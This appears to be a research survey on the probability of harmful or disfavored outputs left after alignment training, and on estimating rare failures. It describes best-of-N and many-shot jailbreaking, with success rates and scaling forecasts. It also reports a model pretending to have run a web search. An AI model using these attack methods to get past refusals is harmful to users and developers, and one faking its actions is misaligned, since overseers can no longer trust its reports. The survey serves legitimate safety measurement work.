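# What the probability of disfavored behavior left after alignment training predicts about later failures

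## What alignment training does to a model's output probabilities

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a starting text, called the prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. A program then draws one piece at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the prompt, and repeats the process. Training on a very large body of web pages, books and code (pretraining) produces a base model, which continues almost any prompt in the manner of its sources, including a request for help with a crime. Developers therefore train the model further, on examples or preferences, to make it helpful and safe. This is called alignment training, and disfavored behavior is any output that developers want the training to make less likely, such as harmful compliance or deception.

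Alignment training lowers the probability of disfavored behavior but does not bring it to zero. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found that strongly aligned models produced harmful outputs much less often than weakly aligned ones, which fits earlier findings that alignment reduces such outputs without eliminating them. The probability that remains, called the residual probability, means little without the prompts and the measure used to obtain it. What can be inferred from it about the model's later behavior depends in part on how training produced it.

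### Tokens, logits and whole answers

The pieces of text are tokens, which can be short words, fragments of longer ones, or punctuation marks. At each step the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A token whose logit is 3 higher than another's is therefore exp(3), or about 20, times as probable. The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so every token keeps some probability. Many deployed systems cut off the least likely tokens, but this is a setting of the sampling program, not the model. The probabilities sum to one, so lowering one token's probability in training raises the probability of others.

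The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability below one in a billion. The chance that a model complies with a request is the sum of the probabilities of an enormous number of complying answers, nearly all of them very improbable.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates how further training changes these probabilities by comparing how two models complete a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B supplies the name, then continues with jumbled dates and fragments of web text. Tülu 3 405B, which has had full post-training, names George W. Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. Both models produce the right name, but they assign different probabilities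 to the text around it.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to make such a change. Developers collect example answers and adjust the weights so that each next token of each example becomes more probable. If the examples are refusals, compliance becomes less probable only because refusal becomes more probable and the probabilities must sum to one. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) points out that standard SFT also has no term in its training objective that keeps the model close to how it was before training. This matters when someone fine-tunes an aligned model again.

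Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) evaluates whole answers and, unlike SFT, learns from bad ones as well as good ones. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three phases, the first of which is SFT. In the second, the model produces pairs of answers and people mark the better one in each pair. A separate network, the reward model, then learns to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts how likely people are to prefer one answer to the other. In the third, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's weights to increase the score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

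The same paper introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on the pairs, without a reward model. For each pair, DPO computes how much the log probability of the better answer has risen since the start of training and subtracts the same quantity for the worse answer. The loss falls as this difference grows. It depends only on the difference, so it does not fix the probability of either answer. In safety training, the better answer can be a refusal and the worse one a harmful reply, as *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes.

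### The optimum under a KL penalty

The penalty in RLHF is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum, over all outcomes z, of P(z) × log(P(z)/Q(z)). It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. RLHF maximizes the average reward minus λ times the KL divergence of the new model from the starting one, where λ is the penalty weight (most papers write β). The starting model is usually the SFT model, which already differs somewhat from the base model.

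Without the penalty the best policy is a degenerate one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that maximizing reward alone puts all probability on the single highest-scoring answer, or on several if they tie. With the penalty, the optimum for any given prompt has an exact form:

new probability = starting probability × exp(reward / λ) / Z

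Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To derive the formula, we write the objective as a sum over answers, require the probabilities to sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to each answer's probability to zero. The log of the new probability then equals the log of the starting probability plus reward / λ plus a constant, and we exponentiate both sides. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

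If every answer starts with a probability above zero and rewards are finite, every answer ends with a probability above zero, because the exponential is never zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states this as a theorem. The slope of the KL penalty becomes infinitely steep as a probability approaches zero, so keeping a small enough probability always lowers the penalty by more than it reduces the reward. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the result depends on this steep slope. Under a penalty without it, the optimum can give some answers zero probability.

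Suppose that compliance and refusal start out equally likely on a prompt, refusal earns 5 more reward, and λ is 0.5. The odds of compliance then fall by a factor of exp(5/0.5) = exp(10), to about 1 in 22,000. With λ at 1, the factor would be exp(5), about 148. With λ at 0.25, it would be exp(20), about 485 million. The factor doesn't depend on the starting odds, so if compliance had begun at 1 to 1,000, the same training would have left it near 1 in 22 million. Two complying answers that earn equal reward are also reduced by the same factor, so they keep the ratio they had in the starting model. If real training followed the formula, the probabilities left on disfavored answers would be a scaled-down version of those the model had before the reward stage.

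The guarantee fails when rewards are infinite. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) note in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that if people are certain to prefer one answer to another, the preference model implies an infinite difference in reward, and the worse answer's probability goes to zero at any finite λ. Every preference looks certain in a finite dataset where each pair has a single label.

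### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula holds for each prompt separately, but a training run adjusts one set of weights on a limited set of prompts. On a prompt unlike these, the model's output probabilities depend on how the network generalizes, which the formula doesn't describe. Even on the training prompts, as Korbak and colleagues observe, the network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution with any setting of its weights, and training only approximates it.

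Reinforcement learning also corrects bad answers less often as they become rarer. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that a bad answer loses probability directly only when the model generates it during training. At a probability of 1 in 22,000, a run that draws eight answers per prompt would have to return to the same prompt about 2,750 times to expect a single complying answer. To test the effect, Zhao and colleagues trained a small model, DistilGPT2, on one prompt with outputs of at most two tokens, short enough to compute the total probability of swear words exactly. Ordinary reinforcement learning cut that probability quickly at first, then barely reduced it further. A method that deliberately sought out bad outputs to suppress them drove it much lower, with almost the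 same average reward. The plateau therefore came from the sampling, not from a tradeoff with reward. However, the setting is tiny, and those runs had no KL penalty.

The objective also constrains the residual probability only weakly. In the worked example, a model that never complied would fall short of the optimum by about 0.00002 units of reward, and one that complied once in a thousand tries would fall short by about 0.001. These differences are so small that an optimizer working with noisy samples can't distinguish between nearly all the rates from zero to one in a thousand, and a run that stops when average reward levels off could stop anywhere in that range. A real model's residual probability therefore depends partly on when its developers stopped training.

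The stopping point matters even more under DPO. Fisch and colleagues show that when no answer appears in more than one pair and the model is flexible enough, λ affects how fast training approaches its end point but not where that end point is. Experiments in *3D-Properties* (2024) show that preferred answers gain probability at first and then lose it as training continues, while answers absent from the data gain probability.

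In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues gave the name likelihood displacement to a drop in the probability of preferred answers while the training loss falls. The gap between better and worse answers still widens because the probability of the worse ones falls faster. The probability that both lose must go to other answers, and whether the displacement is benign or catastrophic depends on what those are. In experiments with a single prompt and one-token answers, training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but the tokens that gained probability were spelling variants of "Yes". Training the smaller OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that rose most.

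In the experiment that bears on residual probability, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two moderately aligned models solely to refuse unsafe prompts. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals, so the training lowered the probability of one refusal in favor of a very similar one, and the probability that both lost went to compliant answers. Razin and colleagues attribute the effect to similarity between the two answers in the network's internal representations. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers prevented the drop in refusals. Adding an SFT term to raise the probability of the preferred answer also prevented it, although refusal rates rose less than with filtering.

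It is less clear how far this applies to ordinary practice. A refusal paired with a harmful reply is a much safer training pair than two refusals, and in the same study, DPO on a human-labeled set of answers from varied models caused no displacement. Lambert writes that the practical effect of displacement is not well known. *MaPPO* (2025) summarizes a later argument by Rafailov and colleagues that some of the fall in probability follows from the math. Averaged over the starting model's own answers, the change in log probability equals minus a KL divergence, so it is negative whenever the model changes. That cannot fully explain displacement, since Razin and colleagues also found it in models without the initial SFT phase.

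Other work attributes the cause to softmax. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect", in which lowering the probability of an already improbable answer also lowers that of nearly all the others and raises that of the answer that was already most likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces the pattern in logistic regression, a far simpler classifier, which suggests that it doesn't depend on DPO or language models. Pipano and colleagues attribute the cause to the loss itself. They prove that DPO's loss can also be derived from a penalty that covers only the answers in the dataset. Under that weaker penalty, the optimal model gives every answer in the data, good or bad, at most 1/e (about 37%) of its starting probability, provided some answer outside the data earns at least as much reward.

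Researchers also disagree about the remedies. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding the pairs that cause displacement and reports better results from keeping them and training on them differently, though it used general helpfulness data, not refusals. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found that with an SFT term in the loss, the probability of preferred answers ended almost where it started, while that of rejected answers fell steeply. Reinforcement learning on a model's own fresh answers can have a similar problem. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found that correct answers to mathematics problems gained little probability, or lost some, after updates that penalized similar wrong answers. Yet dropping those penalties lowered average performance by 1.3%.

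### Four later failures

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an aligned model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. It changes only the text before the answer, not the model's weights. Many-shot prompting, also without changing the weights, fills a prompt with many examples of a behavior so that the model continues the pattern. It relies on the same ability that lets a model learn an ordinary task from examples.

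The other two failures come from changing the weights. In reversal by fine-tuning, further training brings back behavior that alignment training had made rare. This can happen even with benign fine-tuning, where the new data contain nothing harmful. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on narrowly flawed data, such as insecure code, misbehaves broadly, including on subjects unrelated to the flaw.

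One possible explanation for all four failures is the disfavored behavior that alignment training failed to remove. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) explains jailbreaks this way, modeling image-and-text systems as switching between a safe mode and a harmful one. In this model, alignment lowers the probability of the harmful mode but never to zero, and a suitable context raises it again. If so, lowering the leftover probability further should make a model safer. But the leftover probability may also be large because training barely covered some kind of prompt. The thin coverage would then explain both the leftover probability and the failure, and lowering that probability alone might change little. Or the leftover probability could depend on λ, the choice of pairs and the stopping point, while the failures depend on how training changed the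 network internally. It is therefore unclear whether the leftover probability is a cause of these failures, a symptom of how training worked, or neither.

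## Ways to measure the probability that is left

Researchers treat at least five different quantities as the residual probability of a behavior, and they often substitute a sixth that is easier to obtain. These numbers can differ by many orders of magnitude for the same model.

| Measure | Definition | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled failure rate | Share of answers to a set of prompts that show the disfavored behavior | Answers only |
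| Elicitation probability | Chance that a random answer to one fixed prompt shows the behavior | Answers only, but a great many |
| Log-probability of a fixed bad answer | Sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, given the prompt | Token probabilities for text that the tester supplies |
| First-token margin | Logit of the likeliest refusing first token minus that of the likeliest complying one | Logits or log probabilities at the first position |
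| Latent weight (w) | Share of a badly behaved component in a mixture that describes the model | No access is enough without further assumptions |
| Forced-choice rate | How often the model picks the misaligned option in a multiple-choice question | Answers only |

### What each measure misses

The sampled failure rate is the most direct measure. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had a candidate model write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations and used another model to grade the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. The rates depend on the choice of prompts and on the grader's mistakes. They are also averages, so a rate of 0.1% could mean that every prompt fails once in a thousand tries or that one prompt in a thousand fails every time.

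*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between these cases by measuring each prompt's elicitation probability. Many safety tests can't do this because they generate only one answer per prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. When the models chose the most likely token at every step, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 random samples per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

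An elicitation probability applies only to the exact wording of its prompt. Angell and colleagues estimated Phi-4's elicitation probability at about one in a million for one request about spreading xenophobia. Another model then reworded the request 25 times without trying to get around the refusal, and the highest probability among these versions was 19%.

Computing the log-probability of a fixed bad answer takes much less computation. The tester appends the answer to the prompt, runs the network once, and adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. Jones and colleagues point out that this misses every other answer that gives the same information. A 40-token harmful answer whose tokens each have probability 0.5 has a probability of about 10⁻¹². If there are a billion harmful answers about that likely, their combined probability is about 10⁻³. Training can also make one harmful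 sentence less likely but a paraphrase of it more likely, in which case the fixed-answer measure would improve even though the model would be no safer.

Jones and colleagues also measured the probability of a single revealing keyword, given the words before it in the answer. That probability is higher, but it applies only when the model has already begun to comply.

The first-token margin can also be computed from a single run of the network. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) defines it as the refusing token's logit minus the complying token's. Subtracting their log probabilities gives the same number, because the softmax denominator cancels. A margin of 6.9 means the refusing token is about 1,000 times as likely as the complying one. But a model that starts to comply may still go on to refuse. If it did so 99 times in 100, and compliance always began with that one token, the elicitation probability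 would be about 10⁻⁵ rather than 10⁻³.

The first word can also fail to show whether a model will refuse. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the first token as a stand-in for refusal and acknowledges this limitation. In about 10% of its cases, the model began with the same word when it refused a request and when it answered a jailbreak version of that request.

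The latent weight comes from a way of describing the model, in which each answer's probability is a weighted average over two components:

P(answer) = w × P_bad(answer) + (1 − w) × P_good(answer)

If the good component never misbehaves, a prompt's elicitation probability equals the latent weight w times the rate at which the bad component misbehaves on that prompt. An elicitation probability of 10⁻³ could therefore mean that w is 10⁻³ and the bad component always misbehaves, or that w is 0.1 and it misbehaves 1% of the time. More samples from the same prompt can't distinguish these cases. The latent weight matters mainly for theory, including a proof about prompts that a later section covers.

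Measuring misbehavior with forced-choice questions requires neither a judge nor a long wait for a rare event. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions for each kind of misbehavior, with one misaligned option among four, and sampled 20 answers to each. They discarded any question on which one of three leading models chose the misaligned option more than 20% of the time, so the measured rates partly depend on how they selected the questions.

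Choosing an option is also different from acting on it. Jones and colleagues, who used questions with two options, warn that the answers might not reflect behavior on open-ended prompts. Chen and colleagues found some evidence of such a gap when they removed suspect examples from a fine-tuning dataset. In all four models they trained on the filtered data, forced-choice misbehavior rose less than with the full dataset. In open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1, however, the benefit of filtering was within the margin of error.

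### Why small rates are hard to estimate

Suppose a model gives n independent answers without a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about −log(0.05)/n, or 3/n. A thousand answers without a failure are therefore compatible with a rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. Ruling out rates above one in a million with the same confidence takes about three million answers without a failure.

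If the samples come from many prompts, the bound applies to the average rate over prompts like them. It places almost no limit on the rate for the worst prompt.

Measuring a small rate takes even more samples than bounding it. The relative standard error of a sampled rate is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. A relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures, or ten million samples at a rate of 10⁻⁵. Ten failures in 10,000 samples give a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

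Williams and colleagues looked for new kinds of misbehavior in about 700,000 replies. With no failures, the 3/n rule would give a bound of about 0.0004%, but they set their detection threshold at about 0.003% because they assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new behavior only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new behaviors.

A failure rate of zero also can't be compared with other rates on a logarithmic scale, because zero has no logarithm. Williams and colleagues estimate the rate from K failures in N samples as (K + ½)/(N + 1). For zero failures in 100,000 samples this gives 0.0005%, which depends only on the sample size.

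### Estimators for rare events

Importance sampling reduces the number of draws needed by sampling from a different distribution, the proposal, in which failures are common. Each failure x counts as p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is its probability in the original distribution and q(x) is its probability in the proposal. Draws that aren't failures count as zero, and the estimate is the average over all draws.

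Suppose failures make up 0.1% of a model's answers and 50% of the proposal's, and the proposal makes each failure 500 times as likely. About 50 of 100 draws from the proposal will be failures. Each counts as 1/500, so the average over all 100 draws will be about 0.001, which is the correct rate. With 100 draws from the model itself, we would probably find no failures. The method is unbiased (correct on average) as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the model can.

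Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, sampled random prompts instead of random answers. They estimated how often a prompt from a specified distribution would make a given token the model's top choice. They used small models of one to four layers and chose tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, measured by running 2³² (about 4.3 billion) prompts. Each estimation method could use only 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls, too few for plain sampling to be informative.

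Importance sampling was the most accurate method. Wu and Hilton also tried methods that fit a distribution to the model's activations or logits on ordinary prompts and extrapolate into its tail, without searching for failing prompts. The simplest of these fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit. It barely improved on guessing the same probability for every token, which is a reason not to estimate failure rates directly from logit margins.

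Angell and colleagues extended importance sampling to whole answers from a fixed prompt. They first make a less safe version of the model by shifting its internal activations while it writes. They bring this version closer to the original by mixing the two models' token probabilities and by returning to the original model after the first few tokens. After testing different settings on 10% of the requests, they keep the one that should give the lowest error. They then sample answers from the resulting model, have a judge model label them, and weight the harmful ones as above. The estimates matched those from 10,000 plain samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates near 10⁻⁴.

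The method needs the model's weights, and errors by the judge affect its estimates. The comparison left out requests for which 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful answer. Some of the estimates are far below the range the comparison covered, down to 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4, and confirming them by plain sampling would take too many samples to be feasible.

Importance sampling is also sensitive to the proposal distribution. The weight of a long answer is a product of many token-level ratios, so a few draws can dominate the average. If the proposal rarely produces the kinds of failure that the original model would, most runs will give an estimate that is too low.

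*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) tested Angell and colleagues' importance sampling method on TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, and counted toxic stories as failures. On a prompt with a failure rate of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, the method was less precise than plain sampling. Its estimates from runs of 14,336 samples had a standard deviation of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, compared with the roughly 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ that plain sampling would have had with the same number of samples. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B on requests about illegal goods, the method's average estimate of the failure rate was 0.57%, while plain sampling gave 0.25%.

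Their own method, weighted ensemble sampling, draws every token from the original model. It starts many answers in parallel and gives each an equal share of the total probability. At intervals, it groups the partial answers by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then copies answers in groups that have few, drops some from groups that have many, and adjusts the shares so that each group's total share stays the same. The estimate is the combined share of the answers that end in failure.

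This method gives an unbiased estimate even when the grouping is poor, but poor grouping makes it need more samples. On the same TinyStories prompt, the best versions were about twice as efficient as plain sampling, while a version with random groups was about five times less efficient than plain sampling. Even the best estimates had a standard deviation larger than the probability itself.

Weighted ensembles have a clearer advantage when researchers change their definition of failure after sampling. On another prompt, Liu and colleagues widened the definition this way, which raised the true rate to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. The old importance samples gave an estimate of only 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, because their proposal distribution had concentrated on the original kind of failure. Weighted ensembles that used the model's internal activations for grouping came within about 2% of the true rate.

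Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a chain of more common steps. For example, a probability of 10⁻⁶ is the product of six steps with probability 0.1 each. The estimator starts with a random population and keeps the 10% closest to failure. It then makes varied copies of these to restore the population, and repeats until failures are common.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applied splitting to the activations of the small models that Wu and Hilton had studied. Importance sampling over prompts often found no failures for the rarest tokens and so gave an estimate of zero. Splitting mostly avoided this and was less biased than the best extrapolation method, which tended to overestimate. That bias could give the extrapolation method a better score than splitting when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily.

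Some estimators need only the model's answers. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used splitting to estimate how often prompts trigger extremely long or repetitive answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. They drew prompts from an artificial distribution based on another model's token embeddings, so they caution that the results don't estimate how common the behavior is in deployment. The method in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) learns which inputs tend to cause errors and samples more of them. The paper reports a relative standard error of about 1% for models with error rates of 0.01% to 0.1%.

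Among methods for estimating how often a model gives harmful answers, the largest reported reduction in sampling comes from one that is not guaranteed to be unbiased. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) blended the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version that no longer reliably refuses, giving the original model a weight of α. They measured the compliance rate at values of α where compliance was common. The logarithm of this rate fell roughly linearly as α rose, so they extended the line to α = 1 to estimate the original model's rate. This required up to 30 times fewer answers than plain sampling. They note that the linear trend is only an empirical pattern and may not hold elsewhere.

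### What "predicts" can mean

The 30-fold saving applies to ranking prompts, not to estimating their exact rates. Pernice and Aranguri took harmful requests that Qwen had refused in all 100 tries. They tested whether their estimates were higher for the requests it answered at least once in 100,000 tries than for those it never answered.

They scored this with AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random failing case above a random non-failing one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so it would stay the same even if every estimate were 1,000 times too high.

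A measure might predict which prompts are most likely to make a given model fail. It might instead predict which behaviors are most likely, showing for instance that a model is more likely to flatter users than to deceive them, or which models and training runs will fail most often. A measure that does one of these well may not do the others well. The first-token margin, for example, could rank prompts well within one model but be misleading when used to compare models that begin their refusals differently.

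Williams and colleagues compared predicted and actual misbehavior rates for 60 combinations of behavior and model release. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation was 0.91, where 1 would mean that the points fell exactly on a rising straight line. The correlation is probably high partly because some behaviors are consistently more common than others. In GPT-5.4's actual use, for example, disallowed sexual content appeared in about 110 of every 100,000 replies and disallowed self-harm content in about 4. For that model, the predictions were no better on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

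Simulated deployments were more useful when the change between models was large. Among disallowed-content behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests that used deliberately difficult prompts. However, the comparison covers only 13 cases.

A correlation on a logarithmic scale would be the same even if every prediction were ten times too low. Calibration measures whether the predicted rates match the actual ones. Most of Williams and colleagues' predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rates, but the worst one for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. They predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, the model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000.

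Chen and colleagues found a similar difference between ranking and calibration when they predicted whether fine-tuning a model on a particular dataset would increase a particular kind of misbehavior. They gave the same four signals to a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and to a simple statistical model fitted to earlier training runs. The two ranked cases almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.785 and 0.801.

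Their Brier scores were much further apart, at 0.206 for the language model and 0.134 for the statistical one. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the misbehavior increased and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Misbehavior increased in about 22% of the test cases, so a forecaster that gave every case a probability of 22% would have scored about 0.17. The language model's probabilities were less accurate than this constant forecast, even though it ranked the cases well. A developer could use its forecasts to choose which training run to audit first, but not to decide whether a risk is low enough to accept.

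## Repeated sampling and failures at deployment scale

A failure too rare to appear in a test can be almost certain to occur once the model is deployed. Suppose each answer shows a disfavored behavior with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that none of n answers shows it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 10⁻⁵, the chance of at least one failure is 1% in a test of 1,000 answers, 63% in 100,000 answers, and 99.995% in a million.

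For small p, the probability of at least one failure in n answers is close to 1 − exp(−np), where np is the expected number of failures. Once np is well above one, at least one failure is almost certain, and the number of failures matters more. A system that fails once per 100,000 answers on average will fail about 1,000 times in 100 million answers.

### When the average rate is not enough

Even a perfectly measured average failure rate can give a wrong prediction, because some prompts fail more often than others. The average is enough if every answer is to a new prompt drawn at random. But if someone repeats the same prompts many times, those with high failure rates fail within the first few tries, leaving the ones that rarely fail. If p is a prompt's chance of failure on each try, the share of prompts without a single failure after n tries is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all prompts. That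 share is never smaller than (1 − p)ⁿ computed from the average p, and it can be far larger.

How much larger depends on the distribution of rates. A convenient choice is the beta distribution, a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density is p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1) / B(a, b), where B(a, b) is the constant that makes the total probability one. The mean is a/(a + b), and when a is below 1 the density piles up near zero. To get the unbroken share S(n), we multiply the density by (1 − p)ⁿ and integrate over p. The multiplication only raises the exponent of (1 − p) by n, so the integral is another constant of the same kind:

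S(n) = B(a, b + n) / B(a, b) = [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × [Γ(b + n) / Γ(a + b + n)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large n, the second bracket approaches n^(−a), so the unbroken share falls as a power of n, and b affects only the constant in front. This happens because the prompts still unbroken after n tries mostly have rates below about 1/n, and the share of prompts with rates that low is proportional to n^(−a).

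With a = 1 and b = 99, the mean rate is 1% and the formula reduces to 99/(99 + n). After 1,000 tries, 9% of prompts are unbroken. If every prompt had a rate of exactly 1%, only 0.004% would be. A smaller a with the same mean makes the difference larger still:

| Rates (mean 1% in every row) | Unbroken after 100 tries | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt at 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Effectively none |
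| Beta with a = 1, b = 99 | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| Beta with a = 0.1, b = 9.9 | 78% | 63% | 50% |

A test that takes one answer per prompt would show a failure rate of about 1% in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, a tester has to sample each prompt more than once.

### Forecasting how many requests will break

Researchers have mostly studied these curves through best-of-N jailbreaking, in which a program submits a harmful request up to N times with small random changes and counts the attack as successful if any answer is harmful. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) introduced the method and tested it on 159 requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of them when asked once with the request unchanged, and with 78% at least once in 10,000 varied tries.

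With 500 tries per request, randomly varying the wording got harmful answers from GPT-4o to 22 times as many requests as resampling answers to the original wording. Yet a varied prompt that had succeeded once produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time when repeated. The p in the formula is therefore an average over both wordings and sampled answers, and it depends on how the tester varies the wording.

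Hughes and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of the attack success rate (the share of requests for which at least one try succeeded) fell roughly as a power of the number of tries. From fits to the first 1,000 tries, they predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. The predictions were consistently too low for the models that ended with the highest attack success rates.

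A power law is surprising here because the probability that any single request remains unbroken falls exponentially with the number of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this exponential pattern for individual requests in the same data. It also proved that the average follows a power law with exponent −c if the density of per-attempt success rates p across requests behaves like p^(c−1) near zero, for some positive c. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. The beta distribution has this density near zero with c = a, but any other distribution with the same shape there gives the same exponent.

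The theorem also accounts for an exception, Llama 3 8B, against which success rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues found that every request had succeeded at least once within the allotted tries, so there was no group of very resistant requests left to slow the rise in the average success rate.

Schaeffer and colleagues offer two conjectures about why rates have this shape near zero. People who build benchmarks may aim for a spread of difficulty, and researchers may be more likely to report a neat pattern when they find one. If either is right, the exponent partly reflects how the requests were chosen, so a developer could not measure it on one benchmark and assume it holds for real users' requests.

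For a fixed set of requests, though, forecasts can be accurate. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the beta law to predict the success rate after 1,000 tries per request from the results of 100. The method estimates *a* from the number of successes on each request, then multiplies the share of requests still unbroken after 100 tries by (100/1,000)^*a*. If 20% of requests were unbroken after 100 tries and *a* were 0.5, the predicted unbroken share after 1,000 tries would be 20% × 0.316, or about 6%.

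Across 12 combinations of attack method, model and judge, the average error was 1.66 percentage points. Putting each request's observed rate directly into 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ gave an average error of 12.04 points. This simpler method treats a request with no successes in 100 tries as having a rate of zero, so it predicts that the request will never break. But such a request could easily have a true rate of 0.5%, and would then almost certainly break within 1,000 tries.

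Even the better method was off by up to 6 points, and the choice of judge made a larger difference. For one attack on Llama-3.1-8B, the measured success rate after 1,000 tries was 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with another.

### What happens to the most resistant requests

The beta law is least reliable beyond the range of the data. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of best-of-N jailbreaking, applied it to results in which attacks succeeded on nearly every try for some requests and never succeeded in 100 tries for many others. A single beta distribution could not represent this pattern. The modified fit assigns some requests a success rate of exactly zero, so the predicted overall success rate levels off below 100% however many tries an attacker makes.

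A hundred tries can't establish that a rate is zero. A request with a failure rate of one in 10,000 would produce no failures in 100 tries 99% of the time. In principle no rate is zero, but a system that cuts off the least likely tokens could make some harmful answers impossible. Whether the curve levels off or only slows down therefore depends partly on the deployed sampling settings, and we can't determine which by extrapolating from 100 tries.

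In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that the power law is only an approximation. He borrows a model from physics in which a particle must cross a barrier to leave a trap. The barrier is the negative logarithm of the probability of a harmful answer, so a barrier of 4.6 corresponds to a probability of 1% and a barrier of 9.2 to 0.01%. Each request has a fixed barrier, and each random variation of its wording adds another of random height. Only the added barrier depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens.

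Averaging over wordings gives each request one effective barrier, and these barriers roughly follow a bell curve across requests. After N tries, the unbroken requests are mostly those with barriers above log N. If the bell curve has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the share of requests still unbroken falls roughly as exp(−(log N − μ)² / (2σ²)). On logarithmic axes, this share falls more and more steeply, while the beta law is a straight line for large N. Resistant requests would then run out sooner than a power law predicts, which is consistent with Hughes and colleagues' low forecasts for the most easily broken models.

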